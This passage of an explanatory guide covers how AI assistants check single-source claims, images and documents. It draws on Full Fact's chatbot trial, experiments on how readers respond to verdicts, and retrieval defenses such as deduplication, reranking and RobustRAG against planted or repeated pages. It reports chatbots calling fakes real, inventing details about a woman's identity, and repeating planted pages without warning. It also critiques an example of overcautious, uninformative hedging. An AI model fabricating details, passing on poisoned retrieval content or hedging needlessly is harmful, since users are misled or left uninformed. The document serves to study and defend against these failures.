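The assistant can also compare the scene with evidence that the uploader didn't supply. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as footage of Tel Aviv. The assistant could check the location by comparing the shop signs, road markings and rooflines with street-level photographs of both cities. A match on several unusual details would establish the place, but not the date. Weather records can rule out a date but do little to confirm one. If the streets in a video are dry and the nearest weather station recorded heavy rain all day, the claimed date or place is wrong. The assistant can check shadows against the sun's position in a similar way.

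Other footage of an event is the best evidence that it happened. A large fire beside a main railway station would have many witnesses, and their videos from different angles would be independent evidence. Matching the street in a file to a real place does not show that the file is genuine, because an AI generator can put an invented fire in a real street.

A match is only useful if someone else can verify it. ChatGPT's response to Full Fact matched the Glasgow video to footage from an Israeli news outlet and gave a date in October 2024 and a street name in Tel Aviv, all of which were wrong. A developer should make the assistant link to the earlier footage or the street photograph whenever it reports a match, so the user can compare it with the material being checked.

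### When a caption confirms itself

Search engines find pages largely through their text, and most of the text around a new picture comes from the person who posted it. Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded hospital and names a town in the caption, and two hundred accounts repost it with the same caption. A reverse image search and a text search for the hospital now each return two hundred pages that name the town. If an assistant concludes from these pages that the picture shows a flood in that town, it has no evidence beyond the original caption.

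An assistant's own answer can become another copy of the disputed claim. Grok called the anaconda video genuine and cited credible-sounding scientific expeditions in support, and many users then cited Grok's verdict as evidence. In another of AFP's cases, Gemini described an AI-generated image of a woman as authentic and made up details about her identity and the picture's likely location. If a user posts such an answer beside the image, a later search could return the made-up details as if someone had reported them.

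AI summaries can still mislead after a fact-checker has published a correction. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches for screenshots from misleading videos that it had already checked. The AI summaries gave misleading information about at least ten of the clips.

To avoid this, the assistant can describe what it sees before it reads the caption, then search for the visible details, such as the name on a sign. As with text, it should count a page as support only if its author could know where the picture came from. The assistant also has to keep track of what it has opened. If the user pasted a link to a post and the system retrieved only the text, the assistant has not examined the picture and should say so.

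### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims its reporters were checking. The reporters put a neutral question to three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 shortly before publishing an article, then asked again afterwards. The results, released in August, list 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after it.

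When several models made the same mistake, Full Fact counted it once, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate or tell which model did best.

Fourteen of the 33 earlier errors involved AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake pictures and videos that at least one model called real. About ten involved footage attributed to the wrong place or event. For instance, one Gemini model mistook a Corpus Christi procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton, and another mistook it for a protest by Polish farmers. Few errors involved rejecting something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. Fact-checkers mostly examine false claims, which give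 a model few chances to reject something true, so this imbalance doesn't show that the models are more prone to believing false claims than to rejecting true ones.

Publishing a fact-check often improved the models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window gave the right answer afterwards. Grok used Full Fact's article to correct its answer about an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still identified the picture as real. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly answered that he was not the mayor. Even reliable corrections come late, because people usually ask about a striking picture before anyone has published a fact-check.

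Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The objection to the channel is fair because the public app may search differently. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made several of the errors, belonged to Google's newest generation at the time. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered before they were published.

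OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and added that some prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The links are a more serious problem for the trial, because if ChatGPT could read a post's caption but not open its picture, its answer doesn't show how well it examines pictures. But users also paste links, and an assistant shouldn't call a picture real if it can't see it.

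### Fabricated screenshots and documents

Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot, or type a letter under a copied letterhead. Because no AI generator is involved, these fakes have no watermark, and a detector trained on AI images is unlikely to flag them. A screenshot of a genuine page looks the same as a faked one and also lacks any signed record, so the file itself often contains no useful evidence.

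The assistant should therefore look for the original. If a screenshot shows a newspaper article, the assistant can search the newspaper's website for the headline, then look for an archived copy. Newspapers rarely remove articles without a trace, so finding nothing is fairly strong evidence that the screenshot is fake. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence if the screenshot shows a social media post, because the author might have deleted it within minutes. The assistant can look up a court order or company filing in the official register by its case or registration number, and can search the council's website for a council notice.

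These checks could have prevented one of the errors in Full Fact's trial, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed statements about flag displays to City of York Council that the council had never published. They would not have prevented another, in which Grok cited an unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence that preparations for a project later known as Number 10 North had begun before Andy Burnham won his seat in Parliament. After establishing that a document is authentic, the assistant still has to check whether it supports the claim.

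### Dismissing real recordings as fake

As fakes improve, people can more easily dismiss real recordings as AI-generated, an advantage often called the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape can do this, and so can an army accused of an attack. An AI assistant can also dismiss real footage by mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept labelling the footage of the market fire AI-generated even after Full Fact had published its article. The footage showed a real fire but had a false caption.

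The claim that AI made an image, video or recording also needs evidence. A politician's bare denial is almost no evidence, because most people would deny an embarrassing recording whether or not it was genuine, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A denial is much stronger evidence if it includes something others can check, such as proof that the speaker was in another country.

A detector's alarm is better evidence than a bare denial, but someone who wants to discredit a recording can try several detectors and report only the one that flags it. If five detectors each flag 10% of real recordings and make their mistakes independently, at least one will flag a given real recording 41% of the time. When a user presents such a result, the assistant should ask what other detectors found, or run the same set of detectors on every file.

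Evidence that a recording is authentic is more useful than the absence of AI marks. The best evidence would be a second recording from another angle. The next best is the original file, which the person who made the recording may still have, ideally with a signed record from the camera. PhotoWorkout, a photography website, reports that Canon launched a signing system for newsrooms in May 2026, with Reuters as its pilot partner, but only for two camera models. Most genuine footage will therefore have no such record for years.

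Some people also have good reason to omit the record. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so its records might expose her. C2PA describes how a human rights organization could use compatible software to remove such details and keep the record valid, but not every source will know how to do this or trust that it worked. Asked whether people should distrust media without a record, C2PA answers "Maybe" and warns against judging a file on that basis alone. An assistant that ignored this warning would be most likely to reject footage from anonymous sources and from bystanders with ordinary phones.

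## What to tell the user

An assistant's search may show that six pages share one origin and that expected records are missing, but the user won't learn this unless the answer includes it. The wording of the answer also affects what people believe. In one experiment, readers believed false headlines more often after an AI had called them uncertain. In another, people trusted wrong health advice more when the chatbot was chatty.

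### The parts of an answer

The answer should open with the verdict, because many people read no further. Meta AI's caution about the Le Point story came in the sixth paragraph, where few readers would have seen it.

After giving the verdict, the assistant says what the artifact is, who published it and what it claims. It then reports how many evidence roots (original sources) it found, rather than how many pages. For example, it might say, "Six pages repeat this, and all of them trace back to one press release," because six links alone could suggest six independent sources.

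Next, the assistant says what it looked for but didn't find, and where it looked. Users can't tell from "I found no other sources" whether it ran one query or twenty. With a specific account, such as "I searched the Texas company register and two local newspapers", a user can point out that the company is in Oklahoma. Finally, the assistant names something that would settle the matter, such as a docket number or an official statement due the next day.

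All of this can fit into a short answer, such as "The footbridge probably dates from 1931. The parish council's website gives that date, and I found no other record online or in the county archive's catalog. The council's minutes should confirm it."

### What a citation supports

The assistant can establish that a document exists by finding it where its publisher put it, and that it contains a claim by reading it. To establish that the claim is true, the assistant needs evidence from someone who was in a position to know.

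A citation looks the same whether the assistant is stating a fact or only reporting what a source says. Suppose an assistant writes "Bixonimania affects about one in 90,000 people" and links to the April preprint. The figure is in the preprint, but the sentence is false. "A 2024 preprint gives a figure of one in 90,000" is true, but a user who asked how common the disease is will probably take it as the answer. The assistant has to add that the preprint's authors made the disease up.

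To catch this mistake, a developer can have the assistant check whether its sentence would still be true if the claim were false. "The seller reports that 83% of users slept better" would still be true, so it doesn't answer whether the product works. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, tells Claude not to deceive people through technically true statements or "misleading implicature." An accurate attribution that leaves the user with a false belief would be this kind of deception.

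### Choosing the verdict

The right verdict depends on what the assistant found and on how much it would have found if the claim were true.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | Good evidence contradicts the claim, or a complete record lacks something it would have to contain | A firm claims to have a license, but the regulator's register does not list it |
| Probably false | No independent source reports it, although a true event would almost certainly have left reports that the search could find | An international hot dog contest with no organizer, venue or other contestants on record |
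| Unverified | No independent source reports it, but there might easily be none even if it were true, and the one source is not reliable enough to decide | A stranger's post about the motive for a shooting an hour ago |
| Probably true | There is only one source, but its author could know, has no reason to lie and is describing something others would not report | The date on which a small town rebuilt its school |

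The assistant can say "true" without qualification when it has independent corroboration or one excellent record, such as a court's own judgment.

"Probably false" and "unverified" are easy to confuse because in both cases the search found no confirmation. Always answering "unverified" makes the hot dog contest seem more plausible than it is, but an assistant that always answers "probably false" will reject many true claims about small places and recent events.

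Professional fact-checkers use different rating categories. PolitiFact has no rating for a claim that nobody can settle, while Snopes has "Unproven". In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), six fact-checkers from leading national news outlets rated new articles as "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". PolitiFact can manage without a category for unsettled claims because it chooses which claims to rate. An assistant needs one because it has to respond to whatever the user asks.

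The verdict "false or misleading" is too broad for an assistant, since it covers both an invented fire and a real fire with the wrong caption. Full Fact writes its verdicts as short sentences instead of choosing from a scale, which suits an assistant better because one item often contains several claims that need different verdicts.

### A supplement that only its seller describes

Suppose a user asks whether Noctavel, an imaginary brand of sleeping capsule, works and is safe. The search returns the seller's product page, its press release and three reviews. The seller claims that 83% of users fell asleep faster in a published clinical trial of 120 adults, and that the capsules have no side effects. All three reviewers repeat these figures and offer discount codes.

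A poor answer would be:

> Yes, Noctavel works. In a clinical trial, 83% of users fell asleep faster, and there were no side effects. Reviewers also recommend it.

Every sentence in the answer could link to a source that supports it, and the answer would still have no independent evidence. The assistant has presented the seller's claims as findings and the reviews as separate support, so the user can't tell that everything came from a company that sells the capsules.

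An overcautious answer would be:

> I can't verify claims about this product. Supplement sellers often mislead people, and Noctavel may be a scam. It's always best to consult a healthcare professional before taking any supplement.

This answer is safer, but it tells the user almost nothing. The assistant could have written the same three sentences about any supplement without searching. The answer also suggests fraud without any evidence specific to this company, which might be a small honest business with a new product.

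A good answer would be:

> I found no independent evidence that Noctavel helps people sleep. Everything I found comes from the company that sells it, including the figures in three reviews whose writers appear to earn a commission. The company cites a published trial of 120 adults, but I couldn't find it in the US trial registry or PubMed's index of medical journals, so it probably doesn't exist. The capsules might still work, because small brands often go untested. I can't confirm that they have no side effects. The label lists valerian, which may add to the effect of other sedatives, so I'd check with a pharmacist first if you take anything that makes you drowsy. If the company sends you the trial's registration number, I can look it up.

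Here the assistant gives different verdicts on the seller's two claims because a published trial should be easy to find, but nobody may have tested a new brand. It also found useful information by looking up the ingredient valerian instead of the brand name, since researchers had studied valerian long before anyone sold Noctavel. The advice about a pharmacist is more useful than the overcautious answer's general warning because it gives the reason and identifies who should worry.

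### How readers respond to an uncertain verdict

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw only the headlines, and others saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 below each one. Half of the participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the rest said whether they would share them.

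ChatGPT rated 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two uncertain. It rated only three of the 20 true headlines true, with four rated false and 13 uncertain. Overall, its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 percentage points when ChatGPT rated them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it rated them uncertain.

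The second result came from only two headlines, so it is weak evidence against ever answering "unverified". The wording may also have contributed to the result. ChatGPT often began uncertain answers with "It is possible that" and then said it had no information, which a reader could easily take as mild support. ChatGPT 3.5 had no web search in this experiment, so it couldn't report that it had looked for evidence and found none.

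Participants may also have been drawing a sensible conclusion. ChatGPT readily called headlines false, so a headline it didn't call false was more likely to be true, and 13 of the 15 headlines it rated unsure were true. But if people reasoned this way, they should also have become more confident in those 13, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change. Still, users learn what a verdict means partly from how an assistant uses its other verdicts, so if it calls most doubtful claims false, "unverified" will sound like an endorsement.

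Fact-checks written by people worked much better. They widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in the true ones. Each opened with a plain verdict, such as "The above claim is False", then described the publisher's reputation and gave brief supporting details. This is a good format for an assistant to copy, but it may not be why the human fact-checks worked better, because they were also always right. The team also collected those responses in 2024, a year after the others, when participants might have known more about the events.

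A much newer experiment tested tone instead of uncertainty. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were trying out an AI health assistant (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The assistant gave all of them wrong information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got a more conversational version found the information more credible.

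Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt users to check the answer. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust on its own. Nearly half of the people offered a button to check whether evidence supported the answer clicked it, and trust fell only among them. A standard disclaimer under every answer is therefore a poor substitute for a specific warning in the text. Because every answer in the experiment was wrong, we can't tell whether checking made people more accurate or just more suspicious.

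Neither experiment tested a current assistant that searches the web, finds one source and explains that it found no other. We don't know how readers would respond to such an answer, or whether "probably false" would work better than "unverified".

### Telling users to search for themselves

When an assistant can't settle a claim, advising the user to check other sources can make them more likely to believe a false one. Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with and without encouragement to search online. In the first, which used articles less than 48 hours old, searching made people 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who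 had rated it as true changed theirs to false. The effect was still there three to six months after publication.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people saw on Google. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, so this doesn't prove that the results caused the difference. Searching also raised belief in true articles, which suggests that people may treat almost any matching coverage as confirmation.

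These experiments tested people searching Google, not AI assistants, and the last of them dates from 2021. Searching had the opposite effect in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where 104 people rated the content of misleading videos as less credible afterward (the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9). The participants doubted the videos before they searched, and their searches may have turned up many rebuttals. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because one of the five experiments by Aslett and colleagues used only COVID-19 articles, and searching still raised belief in the false ones.

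People's search terms seem to have mattered a lot. When they used a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, but none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. An assistant should therefore tell the user exactly where to look, or suggest a query in ordinary words, instead of telling them to search for the claim.

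### "Unverified" or a probability?

When the evidence is thin, some people who build assistants would have the assistant say only that the claim is "unverified", while others would have it say how likely the claim is to be true.

The case for committing to an estimate is that the user has to decide what to do. "Unverified" covers both a claim that is almost certainly false and one that is more likely true than not, and the assistant can often tell these apart. If it withholds its estimate, the user has to guess with less information. Anthropic's constitution calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats even when the answer is simply yes or no. This is one user's impression, but OpenAI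 evidently saw a similar problem, because its *Model Release Notes* list fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements in a March 2026 update.

The case for stopping at "unverified" is that the assistant can report what it found but can only estimate how much coverage a true event would have drawn. A figure such as "30% likely" doesn't show that it depends on this guess, and people may repeat the number without the reasons, as they did with Grok's verdict on the anaconda video. An assistant also gives similar answers to many people, so one bad estimate can mislead all of them. DeVerna and colleagues' results give this side some support too. Four of ChatGPT's seven definite verdicts on true headlines were wrong, and those verdicts lowered belief in the headlines more than its uncertain ones did. Prompts that forced ChatGPT to answer "true" or "false" did not improve its overall accuracy.

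An assistant can call a claim both "unverified" and "probably false", because the first describes only the evidence it found, while the second is an estimate of whether the claim is true. If it has a good reason to lean one way, it should give both answers and the reason: "I found no independent source for this contest, and it probably didn't happen, because an international event would have left some record." A user who knows why there would be no record can then discount the estimate. If the assistant has no such reason, it should say only that the claim is unverified and explain why it can't go further. It should generally give percentages only when someone has measured the error rates or when the user asks for a number, in which case it should give a rough range.

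How far a developer should let a model lean toward a verdict depends on the model. If the claims it calls "probably false" turn out to be false about as often as that phrase suggests, its estimates help users. If not, the developer should restrict it to describing the evidence until training has improved its estimates.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It also asks Claude to be calibrated, expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports, even when that conflicts with an official body's position. These are the right aims for a claim with a single source, but they leave open how Claude should recognize an unreliable site that nobody has written about. Anthropic says it might give Claude more specific guidelines on weighing search results, and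 that it may not publish all such guidelines.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early rule that models should treat attachments and tool outputs as "untrusted data", and any instructions inside them as information, not commands. Anthropic has a similar rule. Such rules protect against a page that contains hidden instructions, but not against one that contains false statements. A model that followed them perfectly would ignore an instruction on Germain's website to praise him, but could still repeat the site's false claim that he had won the contest.

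Other parts of the Model Spec deal with belief more directly. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked models to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources. An August 2026 update clarified how they should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user asks why something happened before anyone has shown that it did. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reorganized the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in practice. He also objected that many of the new examples have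 obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The two companies want much the same thing, though Anthropic is more explicit about misleading a user with true statements. But these documents describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. *SpecEval* (2025) introduced an automated way to check models against their developers' guidelines, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced OpenAI's own tests. For a claim with one source, the experiments with planted pages provide more direct evidence. In those experiments, most of the answers that used the planted page contained no warning.

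### When the user wants a yes

Some users have already made up their minds. In one version of the headline experiment, participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, those who chose to look were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The fact-checks probably didn't cause this difference. People may have opened them hoping for confirmation, then ignored them when they didn't get it.

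Users will often respond to an unwelcome verdict with "But I know this is true." The assistant should ask how they know, because the reply might contain new evidence. If the user was at the event or has a copy of the trial report, the assistant should consider that evidence and say how it changes the verdict. If the user only repeats the claim more firmly, the verdict should stay the same. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", so the assistant can be kind without changing its verdict.

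Suppose the user replies that they have taken Noctavel for a month and sleep better. The assistant has no reason to doubt this, but sleep often improves on its own, so the improvement is weak evidence that the capsules work. The assistant can say that it's glad the user is sleeping better, but that it still has no good evidence that the capsules are the reason. It also shouldn't look for something to disagree with, and should answer with a plain yes when a user's claim turns out to be right.

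### Health claims and accusations

When a mistake could hurt someone, the assistant should give more careful advice, but the stakes don't change how likely the claim is to be true. If the user plans to replace a prescribed medicine with Noctavel, the verdict on the capsules is still "unverified", but the assistant should open by telling the user not to stop the medicine without talking to whoever prescribed it.

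The assistant should not weaken a clear verdict out of caution. If ginger worked better than chemotherapy, cancer specialists around the world would be studying and prescribing it. The assistant should therefore say that the claim is false, because calling it "unverified" would be dangerous. The Model Spec of October 2025 allows this kind of directness. Under it, models should give information on medical questions without making a definitive diagnosis. In its example of a user who gets dizzy on standing up, the approved answer explains the typical cause and when to see a doctor, while the rejected one simply diagnoses the user.

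An accusation against a named person needs different treatment because the person it could harm isn't in the conversation. Suppose the only source is an anonymous blog post that accuses a schoolteacher of stealing from a charity. The assistant should look for a criminal charge, a court record, a statement from the charity and the teacher's own response. It also has to check that any record it finds is about the teacher and not someone with the same name. If it finds nothing, it can say that the accusation comes from one anonymous post and that it found no charge or official statement to support it.

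The AI should not add a probability of guilt, even if it would estimate one for another kind of claim. The estimate would be based on almost no evidence, and someone could post it beside the teacher's name as if it were a finding. The AI also should not declare the accusation false out of fairness to the teacher, since many thefts never lead to a charge. If it finds a record, it must say exactly whether the record shows an arrest, a charge or a conviction, because only a conviction means that a court has found the person guilty.

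## How models weigh repeated documents, and filters that correct them

An assistant's answer depends on how its model weighs the retrieved pages. A model that receives ten pages may treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence, even if nine are copies. Developers can add filters that remove copies, rank pages by reliability or limit the influence of any one page. These filters help when most of the pages were written independently and in good faith, but not when every page has the same origin.

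### Repetition on contested questions

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tests whether repetition can change a model's answer. Its test set, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches that argue for one side or the other. Each model first answered without any documents. It then received up to ten documents supporting the opposite answer, which were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. The last two columns cover only the answers that changed.

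| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Average number needed, distinct | Average number needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" (probably Flash-Lite) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than separate documents did in every model, although ten paraphrases contain no more evidence than one. The comparison may be unfair, because Naphade does not say whether the models read as many documents as paraphrases. A typical question had only four or five documents on each side, while an AI could write any number of paraphrases.

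The last column is better evidence that repetition matters. A model that ignored repetition would change its answer after the first paraphrase or not at all, so the average would be close to 1. The actual averages are higher, so some answers changed only after the model had read the same argument again.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the amount of text equal by giving four small open models the same 160 words from one document, either as a single search result or split into four. When the text was split, the probability of the answer it supported rose by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they merged excerpts from four separate sources into one result, the probability fell by 9 to 32 points. Search tools often split long pages into passages, so a developer can accidentally give one page extra weight. To avoid this, the tool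 should put all the passages from a page into one result.

In Naphade's experiment, repetition had less effect when the model started with one document on each side. In that setup, Llama-3.1-70B gave distinct documents more weight than paraphrases, although some smaller models still did the opposite. Naphade recommends deliberately retrieving documents that disagree. This is good advice for a contested question, but a newly invented claim may have no documents disputing it.

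The order of the documents mattered a little. Llama-3.1-70B was about 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Naphade suggests shuffling the documents, which would at least stop the same document from benefiting every time.

Asking a model which document affected it most gives a developer only weak evidence of undue influence. Naphade asked this on 200 questions, then removed each document in turn to see which had the largest effect. Llama-3.1-70B named the right document on only 26% of questions, when guessing among about nine documents per question would have been right roughly 11% of the time. Part of the difficulty may be that the documents changed this model's probabilities by less than one point on average, which left little to notice. If an assistant reports that it relied mainly on an official record, a developer can test this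 by removing the record and asking again.

### When copies make no difference

Repetition had almost no effect on accuracy in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, an August 2026 study by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues. They asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models had to find the answers in the documents. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five exact copies of it and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five different kinds of document, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia article, it answered 87.8% correctly.

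The two studies are compatible because they gave models different tasks. Ross and colleagues tested whether a model could find an answer that no other document contradicted. If it missed the answer the first time, reading the same text again rarely helped. Naphade tested whether a model would abandon an answer it had already given.

If a user asks how common bixonimania is, a single planted page can lead the assistant to give a false figure, and copies of the page hardly matter. But when the question is whether bixonimania exists, the model needs to weigh the evidence, and copies could make a false claim look well supported.

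All the documents about an event came from the same fictional story, so the gain from using different kinds of document was not due to independent corroboration. Some kinds were also much easier to use. In a larger set of 2,756 questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 84.6% right when its only document was an encyclopedia article, but 61.9% when it was a social media post. Every set of five documents included an encyclopedia article, which might account for most of the improvement, though Ross and colleagues attribute it to diversity itself.

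### Do newer models count better?

The models in these experiments are all well behind today's best. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested four newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 2,976 puzzles. In each puzzle, two sources each issued three reports about an unknown yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the correct probability could be calculated.

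The team also tried telling the models to count each source once. This rule is right for pure copies, but it discards evidence when reports from the same source make separate mistakes. Three agreeing reports count as three independent ones if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports are copies.

Instructing the models to count each source once improved Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when the reports were copies, but worsened them when the errors were unrelated. In the unrelated case, Opus 5.5 and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their estimates went from almost exactly right to roughly 20 percentage points off. Giving this instruction in every case can therefore make a strong model's estimates worse, for instance when a newspaper has published three separate investigations.

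These puzzles show that the best models can do the arithmetic when told how dependent the reports are. Web pages rarely include that information, so the results don't show that the same models would discount copies in a real search.

Newer models can also give too much weight to a page that only looks well supported. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested reasoning models, including GPT-5.4, with sources that cited impossible statistics. In marketing and public health, these sources influenced the models nearly as much as sources with valid statistics did. So an assistant could give a planted page extra weight because it contains precise numbers.

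### Removing copies before the model reads them

The simplest filter deletes every passage that exactly matches one it has already kept. Duplicates are common because a search system may find the same passage both by its keywords and by its meaning, or on several mirror sites.

Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that such a filter removed only 0.16% of the text in a large collection of academic test passages, but 24% in a collection that included successive versions of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and 72% in one built to contain many duplicates. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave nearly the same answers with and without the filter. After a human reviewed the changes that AI judges had flagged, the upper estimate of the share of answers that changed materially was below 5% for each model. Schelpe's company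 makes a deduplication program, but the result is plausible because Ross and colleagues found that extra copies rarely make answers more accurate.

Exact matching misses a copy if even one character has changed, so a filter for fact-checking also has to compare wording, meaning, dates and shared mistakes. It will sometimes treat a copy as a separate source or merge two independent reports. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that no program that reads only the text can always avoid such errors. Two articles might contain exactly the same words whether both reporters interviewed the witness or one copied the other.

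Deleting a copy can also delete new evidence, such as an interview with a second witness at the end of a reprinted press release. Liu, Zhou and Wang propose a method that keeps such material. It groups pages that share an origin, removes the repeated passages within each group, and gives the model one result per group with the remaining text. The developer should also tell the model how many pages each group contained so that it can report, for example, that six pages repeated one press release.

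### Ranking pages by reliability

A developer can also reduce the influence of doubtful websites. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that multiplies a page's relevance score by its source's reliability score. Suppose a planted page scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for reliability, while a newspaper article scores 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.27 and 0.54, so the newspaper article ranks first even though the planted page matches the question better. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of defenses, describes RAGRank, a similar method that includes the source's authority in the search score.

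New and small websites are the main difficulty, because nobody has rated them and someone has to choose their default score. A parish council's new website and a hoaxer's new website would get the same default, since neither has a history. A low score would rank the council's site as low as the hoaxes, while a high score would mean a hoaxer could escape a bad reputation by registering a new address.

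Scores for whole websites are also too coarse for platforms where anyone can publish, and the Fudan team found that most of the domains AI-search services cited most often were such platforms. In a data void, even a very poor score may not lower a planted page's ranking.

A low or missing score is therefore a better reason to search further than to discard a page. The developer should store "unknown" separately from "unreliable", so that the assistant doesn't describe a new site as unreliable. The score should also depend on the page's verified web address, not on the page's claims about itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing confirmed that the evidence came from that source.

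### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that limits how much any page can affect the answer instead of trying to identify hostile pages.

The model answers the question from each page separately and replies "I don't know" if the page is irrelevant. For multiple-choice questions, a program then takes a majority vote. For other questions, it extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. Another version writes the answer one word at a time, adding up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word after reading each page separately.

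With a majority vote, the guarantee is easy to prove. If the leading answer among the honest pages is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are hostile pages, the attacker can't change the winner, because each hostile page can add only one vote to the runner-up. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

The team mostly tested RobustRAG with one hostile passage in ten. On questions about recent news, a planted falsehood reduced the accuracy of an ordinary system using the model Mistral-7B from 69% to 16%. RobustRAG's keyword version was 72% accurate under the same attack. The team could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% of these questions, because a guarantee must cover every possible attack, not just the ones they tried. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system.

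### Ten pages, two hostile and then all ten

Suppose a user asks when a footbridge opened, and the search returns ten pages. Seven give the correct year, 1931, and one has a misprint, 1932. An attacker controls the other two, which give 1950. If each page gets one vote, 1931 wins with seven. Among the eight pages the attacker doesn't control, 1931 leads 1932 by six votes, which is more than the attacker's two. Even if both of the attacker's pages gave 1932, 1931 would still win by seven votes to three.

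The keyword version is less secure here. With its default settings, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least two of ten answers, so both 1931 and 1950 would reach the final step, where the model would have to choose between them.

Now suppose all ten pages are copies of one hostile page. The model answers 1950 ten times, so the vote is unanimous. If the assistant based its confidence on the size of the majority, it would be more confident in the false year than it had been in the correct one.

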